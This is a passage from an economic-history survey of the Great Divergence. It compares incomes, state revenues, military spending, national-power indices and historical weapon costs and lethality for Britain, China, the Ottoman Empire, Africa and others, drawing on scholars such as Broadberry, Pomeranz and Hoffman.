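| Britain ÷ Yangzi Delta | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Netherlands ÷ all China | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Netherlands ÷ Yangzi Delta | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Spain ÷ all China | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For 1750, a historian could put Europe's lead at 2.6 to 1 by comparing the Netherlands with China, or find no lead by comparing Spain with the delta, which was about 50 per cent richer than Spain. For 1820, Maddison puts average income per head in western Europe at about $1,200, twice the Chinese level, and income per head in the United Kingdom at 2.8 times the Chinese level.

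The fixed ratio of 1.75 is a simplification. In a later study, summarised on VoxChina, a website on the Chinese economy, Broadberry and Hanhui Guan estimated income by region for four dates between 1400 and 1850. They put the delta's income 64 to 67 per cent above the Chinese average at three of those dates and 52 per cent above it in the late Ming period. With these ratios, the delta would be slightly poorer than in the table and Europe's lead over it slightly larger.

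Beijing taxed the whole empire and had to defend all of it, so China's average income is more relevant to its power in the Opium Wars than the delta's income. The delta's income is more useful for asking whether the richest Chinese districts could have industrialised when Britain did.

### Parity in 1800?

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz claimed in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the Yangzi Delta was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800. He argued that Britain then pulled ahead because it had accessible coal and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, which eased the demand on its own land. If he was right, the gap opened within a few decades. He relied mostly on scattered evidence about diet, life expectancy, cloth consumption and farm yields, because nobody had yet estimated the delta's GDP.

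The first systematic test used wages. Robert Allen and four colleagues collected data on the pay of unskilled labourers in Beijing, Canton and the delta city of Suzhou from 1738. They priced the cheapest diet that would keep a family alive, added a little cloth, fuel and rent, and divided a year's earnings by the total cost. A ratio of 1 means the wage just covers subsistence. In the eighteenth century, labourers in London and Amsterdam earned several times subsistence, while those in the Chinese cities earned roughly enough to live on, about the same as labourers in Milan or Leipzig.

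This is strong evidence against parity in 1800, because Suzhou was in the heart of the delta and its labourers were no better off than Beijing's. However, a city wage may understate what a typical Chinese household earned, since wage labourers were a small minority in China. Most families farmed their own or rented land, and many also wove cloth. The calculation also assumes the same number of working days everywhere and at all dates, but in the figures Broadberry and Zhai use for Britain, days worked per person rose by 0.19 per cent a year from the 1690s to the 1830s, or about 30 per cent in all.

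GDP estimates avoid both problems and support a similar conclusion about 1800, although they are more favourable to the delta in 1700. In the table above, the delta's income per head was level with that of the Netherlands and ahead of Britain's in 1700, but by 1800 Britain's was 1.8 times the delta's. Even if the estimate for the delta in 1800 is a fifth too low, British income would still be about 1.5 times as high. Zhai's separate estimates from local gazetteers, which do not depend on the fixed ratio, show income per head in the delta falling by 0.23 per cent a year from the 1690s to the 1840s.

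The decline under the Qing could be an artefact of poor records, in which case much of the movement in these figures would disappear. Broadberry and colleagues reply that Pomeranz's dating would still be wrong. Nobody disputes that China was very poor by the mid-nineteenth century, so if its income did not fall, it must already have been very poor in earlier centuries, when Italy was rich. The divergence would therefore have begun in the Middle Ages.

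According to the 2017 working paper by Broadberry and colleagues, Pomeranz had accepted by 2011 that his original claim was exaggerated and had moved his date for the start of the divergence to between 1700 and 1750.

The remaining challenge comes mostly from scholars who date the divergence earlier or distrust the data. Solar (2021), in *China's GDP*, objected that the Chinese estimates gave the government an implausibly large share of the economy, peaking at 35 per cent in the early fifteenth century. Solar's revised estimates lower Chinese income by up to a third, mainly under the Ming, and put the crossover between Europe and the delta in the Middle Ages, followed by convergence in the seventeenth century. Broadberry and colleagues accepted the point about government and lowered their Ming figures by an average of 13.8 per cent, but their Qing figures by only 2.3 per cent.

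In a follow-up paper, *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Solar complained that Broadberry and colleagues had dismissed most of his other concerns, above all about population. Population matters most around 1700. If China had 20 per cent more people then than the series assumes, its income per head was about $860 and Britain's was already 1.8 times as high. Broadberry and colleagues point out that other historians' population figures for about 1700 are close to theirs. Horesh (2023), in *Still Room for Debate on China and the Great Divergence*, argues that the question is still open and notes that much of the argument has depended on real wages. Kent Deng and Patrick O'Brien go further and doubt that the Chinese records can support GDP estimates at all.

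Solar and his opponents disagree mainly about the centuries before 1700. From 1750 both sides have north-western Europe ahead of the delta and pulling away, and no recent estimate shows parity in 1800. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), a summary of the database's latest release, adds that growth in the world economy sped up only after 1820. Britain's growth was slow by modern standards, at 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870, and it overtook its rivals largely because it had few years of decline.

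### Africa

The African figures are based on much less evidence. Most African states south of the Sahara kept no land registers, and few left written price or wage records. Historians' estimates of the continent's population in the mid-nineteenth century differ by tens of millions. Maddison put average African income at $421 in 1700 and $420 in 1820, barely above his subsistence level of $400. These figures are assumptions about subsistence, so the ratios of 3.0 and 4.1 in the first table mostly reflect British income.

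The commonly quoted fivefold gap in income per head in 1913 compares western Europe, at $3,457, with Africa, at $637. Maddison had country estimates for that year for only Egypt, Algeria, Tunisia, Morocco, South Africa and Ghana, which together had about a quarter of Africa's people. Subtracting these countries from his continental total leaves an average of roughly $500 for everyone else, which he assumed rather than measured.

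This assumption does not change the size of the gap very much. Western Europe's lead was about 6 to 1 if the other three-quarters of Africans lived on $400 a head, and about 4 to 1 if they lived on $800. The estimate is much less useful for ranking Africa against Asia, because at $800 a head most Africans would have been richer than Indians or Chinese.

Wage studies suggest that incomes in parts of Africa may have been well above subsistence. Ewout Frankema and Marlous van Waijenburg compared the pay of unskilled town labourers in nine British African colonies from 1880 onwards with the cost of subsistence, much as Allen had done. Wages were well above that cost and rose over time, and in West Africa they were considerably higher than in Asian cities. But the labourers were port and government workers in colonies that exported cocoa, palm oil or groundnuts, and most Africans lived by farming.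 Labour was also scarce relative to land in much of West Africa, which can raise wages even when the economy as a whole produces little.

Evidence on African incomes is even scarcer for the years before colonial rule. The European trading forts on the Gold Coast recorded what they paid African labourers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and Klas Rönnbäck has compared that pay with local food prices. The fort workers lived on the coast amid the Atlantic trade, so their wages are a poor guide to incomes in Asante or the interior. Leandro Prados de la Escosura projected African GDP backwards from the purchasing power of exports per head, assuming that the two moved together in the nineteenth century as they did after 1950. This method probably works best for the colonies that traded most. No one has a usable income figure for Ethiopia or the Zulu kingdom at the time of their wars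 with European armies.

### Why the income gap was smaller than the industrial gap

Bairoch's figures put British industrial output per head in 1900 at dozens of times the Chinese or Indian level, while the ratios of income per head are below ten. Most of the difference arises because the ratio between two countries' incomes is an average of the ratios in each sector, weighted by each sector's size in the poorer country.

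In 1840 China got 66 per cent of its GDP from farming, 8 per cent from industry and 26 per cent from services. At about the same date, Britain got roughly 22 per cent from farming, 36 per cent from industry and 42 per cent from services. British income per head was 4.2 times the Chinese level, so output per head in Britain was about 1.4 times China's in farming, 7 times in services and 19 times in industry. Despite the nineteenfold lead, industry accounts for only 1.5 of the overall ratio of 4.2, because it was such a small part of China's economy.

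The subsistence level of about $400 also limits how far incomes can differ. British income of $4,921 per head in 1913 could not have been more than about 12 times that of any other country. Industrial output per head has no such floor, since people can live with very few manufactured goods.

These weights also provide a check on Bairoch's figures. In 1900 manufacturing made up something like a quarter of British GDP and, with handicrafts included, perhaps a tenth of India's. An income ratio of about 7.5 then implies that British manufacturing output per head was around 19 times India's, whereas Bairoch's shares imply 77 times. Different price bases could explain part of this fourfold gap, but probably not all of it, so his figure for India looks too low. For China, the two sources are roughly consistent.

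The gap in income above subsistence is much larger than the gap in total income. After subtracting $400 a head for subsistence from the 1913 figures, Britain had $4,521 left and China $152, a ratio of about 30 to 1. In 1700, on the newer series, the same calculation gives less than 2 to 1. The 1913 ratio is fragile, because a small error in Chinese income greatly changes the amount left after the subtraction. If Chinese income was really $500, the ratio is 45 to 1, and if it was $650, the ratio is 18 to 1.

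## State revenue, military spending and indices of national power

European governments had become much better at collecting taxes than Asian ones before industrialisation had gone far, and the gap in tax revenue per head was wider than the gap in income per head.

Hoffman's essay *How Europe Conquered the World* puts taxes per head in the late eighteenth century 15 times higher in France than in China, and 40 times higher in England. Hoffman's book prints lower ratios. Its table gives the revenue per head that each central government controlled, in grams of silver:

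| | 1578 | 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 3.56 | 7.03 |
| France | 16.65 | 61.11 |
| England | 10.47 | 180.06 |

In 1776 France collected about 9 times as much revenue per head as China, and England about 26 times as much. With the same European figures, ratios of 15 and 40 would require Chinese revenue of only 4 to 4.5 grams of silver a head. The Qing land and poll tax, with its standard surcharge, came close to that. It brought in about 33.7 million taels a year, or 4.9 grams for each of the 259 million people Hoffman assumes, but this excludes the salt tax and customs duties. Hoffman describes his Chinese figures as upper bounds, so 9 and 26 are lower bounds on the ratios. They could be as high as 15 and 40 if he overestimated Chinese revenue by more than half.

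All three countries were at war in the years shown in the table, and taxes were lower in peacetime. Hoffman reports that the conclusion is the same over longer periods that include both war and peace, and when the tax burden is measured in days of unskilled labour.

### What the silver could buy

Broadberry and colleagues' purchasing-power rate for 1840 implies that goods in general cost about 1.6 times as much silver in Britain as in China, so ratios in grams overstate the difference in what the two governments could afford. If the same was true in 1776, English revenue per head falls from 26 times the Chinese level to about 16 times. The adjustment is rough because British prices changed considerably between 1776 and 1840, but no plausible correction would remove the gap.

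Total revenue depends on population as well as revenue per head. Hoffman writes that by the second half of the eighteenth century France and England each raised more tax in total than China, though each had less than a tenth of its population. His table does not support this for 1776. Multiplying revenue per head by population gives about 1,820 tonnes of silver for China, 1,650 for France (with 27 million people) and 1,210 for England (with 6.7 million). China raised less than either only if its revenue was nearer 4 grams a head, or about 1,100 tonnes in total. On either estimate, the Qing government could probably pay and feed more men than the English government, because silver bought more in China.

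The three states collected similar totals, but the English government did so from about one-fortieth as many people. Historians explain the low Chinese taxes partly by the emperors' fear of revolt and partly by the size of the empire, which made it easier for local elites to divert money on its way to Beijing.

The Qing state also spent its money on a different kind of war. By Hoffman's count, China was at war with foreign enemies 56 per cent of the time between 1500 and 1799, about as often as France or England. Excluding wars against nomads, the figure is 3 per cent. Mounted archers were usually more effective than musketeers on the steppe, so the emperors had good reason to pay for them, but money spent on archers in 1750 added very little to China's strength against a British fleet in 1840.

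These comparisons exclude India because usable revenue data are lacking. The successor states of the Mughal Empire struggled to collect money held locally. Even Mysore, which had perhaps the best fiscal system in South Asia, still had no regular tax revenue in 1725.

### The Ottoman treasury

The Ottoman Empire has much better records than the Indian states. Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, used more than forty surviving budgets from 1523 to 1788. They converted the central treasury's cash receipts into silver and compared them with those of nine European states. In the sixteenth century only France and Spain had larger revenues. By the 1780s Ottoman revenue was barely higher than in the 1560s, while the revenues of most of the other states had grown several times over.

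The Ottoman state's yearly cash revenue per head never exceeded three days' wages of an unskilled building worker in Istanbul, and for most of the period it was under two. It was probably below 4 per cent of GDP, or below 6 per cent including the value of the cavalry that provincial landholders supplied. In most European states, revenue rose from under 5 per cent of GDP in the sixteenth century to between 5 and 10 per cent by the 1780s, and in Britain and the Netherlands it passed 10 per cent.

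Ottoman subjects may have paid far more than the treasury received. The government sold the right to collect taxes to private contractors, called tax farmers, who kept whatever they raised above the agreed sum. Karaman and Pamuk cite an estimate that two-thirds of net receipts in the eighteenth century went to tax farmers, financiers and high officials. About 90 per cent of gross receipts reached the treasury in England, and about 40 per cent in France. Much of the Ottoman weakness therefore came from the government's poor control over its collectors.

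Army sizes followed revenue with some delay. These are soldiers and sailors together, in thousands, from the data that Karaman and Pamuk reprint:

| | 1550 | 1700 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | 140 | 160 | 150 |
| France | 57 | 342 | 268 |
| England | 66 | 191 | 188 |
| Austria | 9 | 62 | 253 |
| Russia | – | 52 | 427 |

Austria and Russia were the Ottoman Empire's main opponents on land. Ottoman forces were larger than those of the two combined in 1700 but less than a quarter as large in 1780. The Ottomans lost most of their wars against both in the decades that followed. Karaman and Pamuk blame low revenue for much of what military historians have attributed to poor discipline, since the janissaries, the sultan's infantry, were often badly equipped and seldom received full pay on time.

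Prices measured in silver were about twice as high in north-western Europe as in the Ottoman Empire by the later eighteenth century, so the difference in silver revenue overstates the difference in soldiers and guns. Price differences affect comparisons of army size less.

The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries in 1826 and took back the last cavalry estates in 1831, and railways later helped the government to bypass the middlemen. Measured in silver, central revenue rose more than fifteenfold between the 1780s and the First World War. Revenue has to be converted into silver because the silver content of the Ottoman coin fell by more than 80 per cent between 1808 and 1839 and prices rose more than fivefold, so revenue in Ottoman money would have risen sharply even if its real value had stayed the same.

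The empire still kept losing territory, and its rivals were also raising more revenue. *How Europe Conquered the World* puts the increase in real tax revenue per head in France and Germany at fifteenfold or more over the two centuries to 1914. On Maddison's estimates, French income per head rose about fourfold over roughly the same period, so the government's share of that income also rose about fourfold.

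### Qing revenue in the nineteenth century

The Qing government fixed its main tax in 1712. The total then barely changed while the population grew, and by 1833 the land and poll tax came to only about 3 grams of silver per person.

On the eve of the First Opium War, Beijing recorded total tax revenue of roughly 45 million taels, or about 0.8 per cent of Chinese GDP on Broadberry and colleagues' estimate for 1840. The British government collected about £52 million in 1840, roughly 9 per cent of the United Kingdom's income. At the silver exchange rate, this was 166 million taels, 3.7 times the Chinese total. Revenue per head was almost 60 times as high in Britain as in China, or about 36 times after adjusting for prices, while income per head was 4.2 times as high.

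Chinese magistrates also collected unofficial fees to run their offices, so people paid more than the official accounts record. Little of the money from these fees was available for an army.

Qing revenue grew after the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, when provincial governments began to tax goods in transit and the customs service, under foreign managers, collected more from trade. It reached about 85 million taels by the early 1890s, nearly twice the 1840 level, and the 1911 budget put it at about 300 million, nearly seven times that level. But silver lost more than half its value against gold after about 1870, and foreign creditors and arms makers wanted payment in gold. In sterling, revenue rose from about £14 million in 1840 to £17 million in the early 1890s and £40 million in 1911, when Britain's was about £185 million. Large indemnities to the powers that had defeated China also took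 a growing share of the new revenue.

### Borrowing for war

Tax revenue understates what the richer states could spend in a war, because those states could also borrow. Eloranta (2016), reviewing Hoffman's book, objects that it plays down the difference between funding war with taxes and with loans. He considers cheap loans from domestic merchants and markets a huge European advantage by the end of the eighteenth century. He also calls the data for China and other states outside Europe "a bit sporadic", though he finds the argument about taxes persuasive.

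A government can carry more debt on the same revenue when interest rates are low. With £1 million a year to spare, it can pay the interest on a debt of £25 million at 4 per cent, but only £8 million at 12.5 per cent. British governments borrowed at around 4 per cent for much of the eighteenth century, and loans covered about two-fifths of their spending during the American War of 1776–83. Karaman and Pamuk put the Ottoman rate at 12 to 15 per cent until the middle of the nineteenth century, and higher in wartime. The Qing government hardly borrowed before the 1850s.

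Governments that collected more tax could also borrow more, because lenders charged lower interest when they trusted a government to collect enough to repay them. Adding loans therefore widens the gap in the tax figures, particularly for the first two or three years of a war.

### Military budgets and the states without them

The standard source for military spending before 1914 is the Correlates of War project, a collection of data on states and wars that the political scientist J. David Singer founded in 1963. It gives yearly military expenditure from 1816, in current pounds sterling until 1913. Miriam Barnum, Christopher Fariss and colleagues have since combined dozens of published series into the Global Military Spending Dataset, which also goes back to 1816. Their statistical model treats each series as an imperfect measurement of the same true figure and produces an estimate with a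 margin of error. Most of those series begin in the twentieth century, so the nineteenth-century estimates depend heavily on the Correlates of War, and agreement between the two datasets is weak evidence that either is right.

The Correlates of War data cover only states that meet the project's tests for membership of the international system, such as diplomatic recognition by the major powers. China and Japan enter in 1860, so the data omit China during the First Opium War and most of the Second. Ethiopia enters in 1898, two years after it beat Italy at Adwa. The Zulu kingdom, Asante and the Mahdist state in Sudan never enter. India is missing until 1947. The British budget also excluded the normal costs of the Indian army, so that budget understates the force Britain could use.

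The European figures are fairly complete. A. J. P. Taylor, in *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe*, tabulated the army and navy estimates of the great powers in millions of pounds, and the Correlates of War figures are broadly similar:

| | 1870 | 1890 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23.4 | 31.4 | 68.0 |
| France | 22.0 | 37.4 | 52.4 |
| Russia | 22.0 | 29.0 | 63.4 |
| Germany | 10.8 | 28.8 | 64.0 |
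| Austria-Hungary | 8.2 | 12.8 | 17.4 |
| Italy | 7.8 | 14.8 | 24.4 |

Hoffman estimates that the great powers' real military spending grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1816 to 1913, or about fivefold over the period. On Maddison's figures, western Europe's output grew at almost the same rate, about 1.9 per cent a year from 1820 to 1913. In peacetime, European governments were therefore spending a similar share of much larger economies on war, and the weapons they bought were better.

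Growth was also uneven over time. The sum of the six totals in Taylor's table roughly tripled, from £94 million in 1870 to £290 million in 1910, while prices changed little. If Hoffman's average is right, spending must have grown slowly between 1816 and 1870. The First Opium War and most of the British conquest of India therefore came before the rapid growth in European military budgets.

Budgets for Asian states are scarce, so most figures rest on an assumption. If the Qing army received half of the state's revenue in 1840, a common share for armies at the time, it had about £7 million at the silver rate, compared with roughly £14 million for the British army and navy. China had some 800,000 men on its rolls, while Britain had about 160,000 soldiers and sailors. Spending per man was therefore under £9 in China and nearly £90 in Britain, a ratio that falls to about 6 to 1 after adjusting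 for prices. Many of the Chinese soldiers probably existed only on paper, so spending on each man who served may have been higher.

The Ottoman government spent about half its budget on its armed forces until the 1840s, according to Karaman and Pamuk. If it had still done so around 1910, when its revenue was about £25 million, it would have spent about £12 million on them, less than a fifth of what Russia spent.

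Japan's military budget was small before its war with China in 1894–95. In 1893 its army and navy cost about 23 million yen, or £3 million. If China's forces took half of its revenue, China was spending about £8 million, far more than Japan, which won the war. Japan then spent some 200 million yen on the war, almost nine times its 1893 military budget, and recovered more than that from the indemnity China had to pay. By 1900 Japan's military budget was about 133 million yen, or £13.6 million, as much as Austria-Hungary's.

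### What colonial campaigns cost

European powers kept most of their strength at home, so the cost of individual campaigns is a better guide to the force an Asian or African state faced than total budgets are.

In the Treaty of Nanjing, which ended the First Opium War in 1842, China agreed to pay Britain 12 million silver dollars for the expenses of the expedition. That was about £2.6 million, or 5 per cent of one year's British government spending, for a war that lasted nearly three years. Britain claimed this sum as the victor, so it may differ from the real cost. The whole indemnity, which also covered destroyed opium and merchants' debts, was 21 million dollars, a third of the Qing government's annual revenue.

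The British expedition to Ethiopia in 1867–68, to free a group of hostages from the emperor Tewodros, cost nearly £9 million, or about 12 per cent of the government's yearly spending. The original estimate was about £3.5 million. The decisive fighting lasted a few hours. Most of the money went on getting some 13,000 soldiers to a mountain fortress about 600 kilometres inland, which required ships, tens of thousands of pack animals, a new harbour and a short railway.

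The reconquest of Sudan in 1896–98 cost about £2.4 million, half of which went on railways. Egypt paid about two-thirds of the total. British taxpayers paid the remaining £800,000 or so, over three years in which their government spent around £300 million.

| Campaign | Cost | Share of one year's British government spending |
|---|---|---|
| First Opium War, 1839–42 | £2.6 million (claimed) | 5% |
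| Ethiopia, 1867–68 | nearly £9 million | 12% |
| Sudan, 1896–98 | £2.4 million, a third of it British | 2% |

Britain therefore won these campaigns with a small fraction of its resources, and distance affected their cost at least as much as enemy resistance did. By contrast, the South African War of 1899–1902, against two small Boer republics whose men had modern rifles, cost more than £200 million, about two years of peacetime spending.

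The conquest of India largely paid for itself. Hoffman describes how the East India Company first drew on money from Britain and on forces that had come to fight the French, then won the right to collect taxes in Bengal and used the revenue to fund campaigns elsewhere in India. It hired the best officers and troops away from its rivals. Indian rulers also faced succession disputes that could take away their gains, while the Company, as a corporation, did not. Comparing British and Indian budgets at the start of the conquest would leave out most of this, because the Company's resources grew with each territory it took.

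### Two indices, worked for Britain and China

Political scientists have tried to reduce these inputs to one number. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in 1972, is the average of a state's shares of six world totals:

CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel output + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) ÷ 6

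Each of the six terms is the state's share of the total for all states in the data. The terms are weighted equally, and none is measured per head.

Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* measures power as GDP multiplied by GDP per head, which equals GDP² ÷ population. The ratio of two countries' scores is therefore the square of the ratio of their GDP per head, multiplied by the ratio of their populations. A small country scores higher than a large one if its lead in GDP per head exceeds the square root of the large country's lead in population.

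In 1850 China had about 412 million people and an income of $600 a head in 1990 dollars, for a GDP of $247 billion. Great Britain had about 21 million people and $3,000 a head, for a GDP of $62 billion. Measured by GDP alone, China was four times as powerful as Britain, which had defeated it in 1842. Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, gives Britain 187 (62.4 × 3.0, in billions and thousands of dollars) and China 148 (247 × 0.6), a British lead of about 1.3 to 1.

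Small changes in the data can erase that narrow lead. In 1840, during the First Opium War, British income per head was 4.2 times the Chinese level at purchasing power parity. Because China had 22 times as many people, Britain needed 4.7 times China's income per head to score higher on Beckley's index, so China scores about 1.3 times as high as Britain. At the silver exchange rate, British income per head was 6.6 times the Chinese level, and Britain scores nearly twice as high as China. With Maddison's figures for 1850, which include Ireland in the British total, the two countries' scores are almost exactly equal.

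The CINC cannot compare Britain and China in 1840 because its data for China begin in 1860. A simplified version for 1860 shows how the index works, using Britain's share of the two countries' combined total instead of shares of the world total. The quantities are rounded estimates.

| | Britain | China | Britain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 29 | 380 | 7% |
| People in large cities (millions) | 6 | 10 | 38% |
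| Iron (million tonnes) | 3.9 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Coal burned (million tonnes) | 75 | 1 | 99% |
| Military spending (£ million) | 27 | 8 | 77% |
| Soldiers and sailors (thousands) | 350 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Average | | | 57% |

Britain scores 57 and China 43 for 1860, which is the right order, since British and French troops entered Beijing that year. The result depends entirely on iron and coal, because Britain's average drops to 37 without those two rows. The calculation also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, which was tying down much of the Qing army at the time.

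Government revenue correctly identifies Britain as the winner against Qing China in 1840, and by a wider margin than either index, at 3.7 to 1 in silver and about 2.3 to 1 after adjusting for prices. This wider margin would be expected if the Qing government had trouble collecting resources as well as producing them.

### How well the indices predict wars

The same measures can be applied to two later wars, using Maddison's estimates for 1890 and 1900. The table shows which side each measure puts ahead, and by how much:

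| War | Winner | GDP | GDP × GDP per head | CINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Opium War | Britain | China, 5 to 1 | China, 1.3 to 1 | no data |
| Second Opium War | Britain and France | China, 2.7 to 1 over Britain | Britain, 1.9 to 1 | Britain |
| Sino-Japanese War, 1894–95 | Japan | China, 5 to 1 | China, 2.7 to 1 | China |
| Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Japan | Russia, 3 to 1 | Russia, 3.1 to 1 | Russia |

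Plain GDP predicts the wrong winner in all four wars. Beckley's measure is right in one, or in two if silver exchange rates are used for 1840, and it comes closer than GDP in the Sino-Japanese War. Both indices fail for Japan. Four wars are far too few to rank the measures, and these four are famous partly because the larger country lost.

Beckley's own tests cover wars and lesser military disputes over two centuries, as well as long rivalries such as Britain's with China and Japan's with China. He found that the side with the higher GDP × GDP per head won more often than the side with the higher GDP or the higher CINC. He also replaced the CINC with his measure in published statistical studies of conflict, and most of them fitted their data better. But any index that separates large, rich states from small, poor ones will do fairly well over so many cases. The stronger side by Arreguín-Toft's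 simpler measure also won most wars.

Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested the CINC more severely in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019). They measured how well the ratio of two states' scores predicted whether disputes the model had not seen would end in victory for either side or in stalemate. The ratio did barely better than always predicting stalemate, which is how most disputes end. A machine-learning model that used the same six components, but could weight them differently from case to case, improved on that baseline by about ten times as much. Much of the CINC's weakness therefore comes from its fixed formula, which gives an extra million peasants the same weight in every war.

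Critics can make the same complaint about Beckley's formula. There is no theoretical reason for income per head to count exactly twice and population only through GDP. Squaring income per head also magnifies any error in estimating it. If Chinese income in 1850 was $472 a head, as Xu Yi and co-authors estimate, rather than $600, Britain's lead on the index rises from 1.3 to 2.0.

The index's treatment of empires is a more serious problem for the nineteenth century. India in 1850 had roughly 230 million people with an income of about $556 a head. Adding India to Britain triples Britain's GDP but multiplies its population by twelve, so its score falls from 187 to about 144. By this measure, conquering India made Britain weaker, although Britain gained the use of the Indian army and its treasury did not pay to feed the Indian population. Beckley could reply that the index compares states governing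 their own people, and that India needed a large garrison after 1857. Even so, the index is poorly suited to colonial powers because it counts poor subjects mainly as a burden, while these powers taxed them and provided few services in return.

Neither index accounts for how far a state had to move its forces. In 1904 Russia had about three times Japan's GDP and a much larger army, but its troops and supplies had to reach Manchuria along a single-track railway several thousand kilometres long, which still had a gap at Lake Baikal when the war with Japan began.

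## The cost and lethality of weapons

Military budgets show what a government spent, but not how good its weapons were. For the centuries before 1800, Hoffman measured the improvement of European weapons mainly from prices. If guns became cheaper while wages and materials did not, gunmakers must have become more productive. For the nineteenth century, when weapons changed too much for simple comparisons, he used rates of fire, range and an index of lethality.

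### Gun prices before 1800

Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, assumes that many small workshops made weapons, that newcomers could enter the trade, and that markets for labour and materials were competitive. Competition would then push the price of a gun down to the cost of making it. If the price fell faster than the cost of the labour, iron and wood that went into a gun, the workshops must have been using less of them. Economists call this growth in total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined. The regression is:

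ln(*p*/*w*₀) = *a* − *bt* + *s*₁ ln(*w*₁/*w*₀) + … + *s*ₙ ln(*w*ₙ/*w*₀) + *u*

Here *p* is the price of the weapon, *w*₀ is the skilled wage, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the prices of the other inputs, with *s*₁ to *s*ₙ as their shares of the cost. The year is *t*, *a* is a constant, *u* is the error, and *b* is the yearly rate of productivity growth. The price of a gun in skilled wages depends on the price of its materials in skilled wages, and any steady fall that material prices do not explain counts as productivity growth. If a pistol costs 20 days' wages in 1600 and 10 in 1700, while iron and wood cost the same number of days' wages in both years, *b* is about 0.7 per cent a year.

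Records rarely give the price of a gun and of all its inputs in the same year, so Hoffman mostly used two substitutes. In one he assumed the cost shares (half for skilled labour, the rest split equally) and took long-run averages for the input prices. In the other he compared the weapon with a civilian product, spades in England and lathing nails in France, which shows how much faster productivity grew in weapons than in spades or nails. Only the accounts of Frankfurt, in Germany, were complete enough for the full regression. The results, in per cent a year, are:

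| Weapon | Period | Against input costs | Against spades or nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| English muskets | 1620–78 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | – | 0.8 |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | – | 0.3 |
| Frankfurt handguns | 1399–1431 | 3.0 | – |

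Long-run productivity growth in large pre-industrial sectors seldom exceeded 0.1 per cent a year, so most of these rates are high. The fastest cover short periods when the weapon was new, as when Frankfurt's metalworkers were learning to make a handgun with less copper. The evidence for muskets is weak, because neither French estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero and the English comparison with spades uses only seven prices.

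The cost of French cannon relative to the cost of inputs fell by 0.6 per cent a year, reaching about a seventh of its initial level after 322 years. Part of the fall came from switching from bronze to cast iron, which cost a quarter to a third as much per kilogram. Iron guns had to be heavier because they were more likely to burst, so an iron gun cost between one-third and two-thirds as much as an equivalent bronze one. Hoffman's French prices are per kilogram, so they exaggerate the saving from the switch.

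Hoffman argues that most of the other errors make productivity growth look too slow. Prices enter the records only once a weapon is selling in quantity, usually after its costs have fallen fastest. The figures treat a flintlock musket as the same product as the matchlock it replaced, although the flintlock freed soldiers from managing a burning cord. Progress in making spades or nails hides equal progress in making guns. The method also leaves out ships, drill, supply and war finance.

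Some errors could instead overstate productivity growth. Saltpetre, a major ingredient of gunpowder, became cheaper in England, which may explain much of the fall in the price of powder. Charles I granted English handgun makers a monopoly in 1631, and if they later lost it, prices would have fallen without any gain in productivity. Hoffman thinks the monopoly had little effect at first and may have grown stronger after England restricted imports in 1661–62, which would hide productivity growth.

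### Guns in China, India and Africa

Hoffman could not calculate productivity growth for Asia, but he found a few gun prices there. In 1619 a matchlock cost 150 grams of silver in China, about twice the price of an English musket. Food was cheaper in China, so measured in food the Chinese gun cost about 5.5 times as much as the English one, or 3.5 times if European food is priced as wheat instead of flour. The Chinese figures come from one official, Xu Guangqi, who wanted the army to adopt Western arms, and Hoffman warns that they may be too few for firm conclusions.

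In India in 1819 a gun cost 54 grams of silver, while the low-quality guns Britain exported to Africa in 1796–1807 averaged 74 grams. Measured in food, however, the Indian gun cost about one and a half times as much as the British one. British food prices were unusually high during the Napoleonic Wars, which makes the British gun look cheap by that measure. A ruler who fed his own gunsmiths faced the food price, while one who bought from European merchants faced the silver price. Importing was therefore a much better bargain for the Chinese government in 1619 than for an Indian ruler in 1819.

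### Rates of fire and Dupuy's index

Hoffman's simplest physical measure is the number of successful shots an infantryman could fire per minute. In about 1600 a French soldier with a matchlock fired one shot a minute, and half of them misfired. Only 40 per cent of the infantry had firearms, so the average was 0.2 successful shots a minute per man. By 1750 every infantryman had a flintlock and fired three times a minute, with one misfire in three, for an average of 2. This tenfold rise amounts to 1.5 per cent a year. A factor of 2.5 in the rise came from the bayonet, which let armies replace their pikemen with musketeers.

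In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman estimates that rate of fire grew by less than 1.1 per cent a year between 1750 and 1911. By this measure, progress slowed just as Europe was industrialising. But useful range also increased, from 120 yards for a musket of 1800 to about 600 for a rifle of 1911, so he needed a measure that combined several qualities.

He took one from the American military historian Trevor Dupuy. The theoretical lethality index estimates how many people a weapon could disable in an hour under ideal conditions. Dupuy first set it out in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a report for the US Army. He multiplied six factors:

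- the number of shots or blows in an hour
- the number of people each strike could hit, if they stood packed together with four square feet each
- the chance that a hit disables its target
- a range factor, 1 + √(effective range in thousands of yards)
- accuracy
- reliability

The Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016) lists the same factors apart from the chance that a hit disables. For the American Springfield rifle of 1903, the 1964 calculation is 600 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.894 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 778. These are the factors and results for several weapons:

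| Weapon | Shots per hour | People per strike | Range (yards) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bow | 100 | 1 | 100 | 20 |
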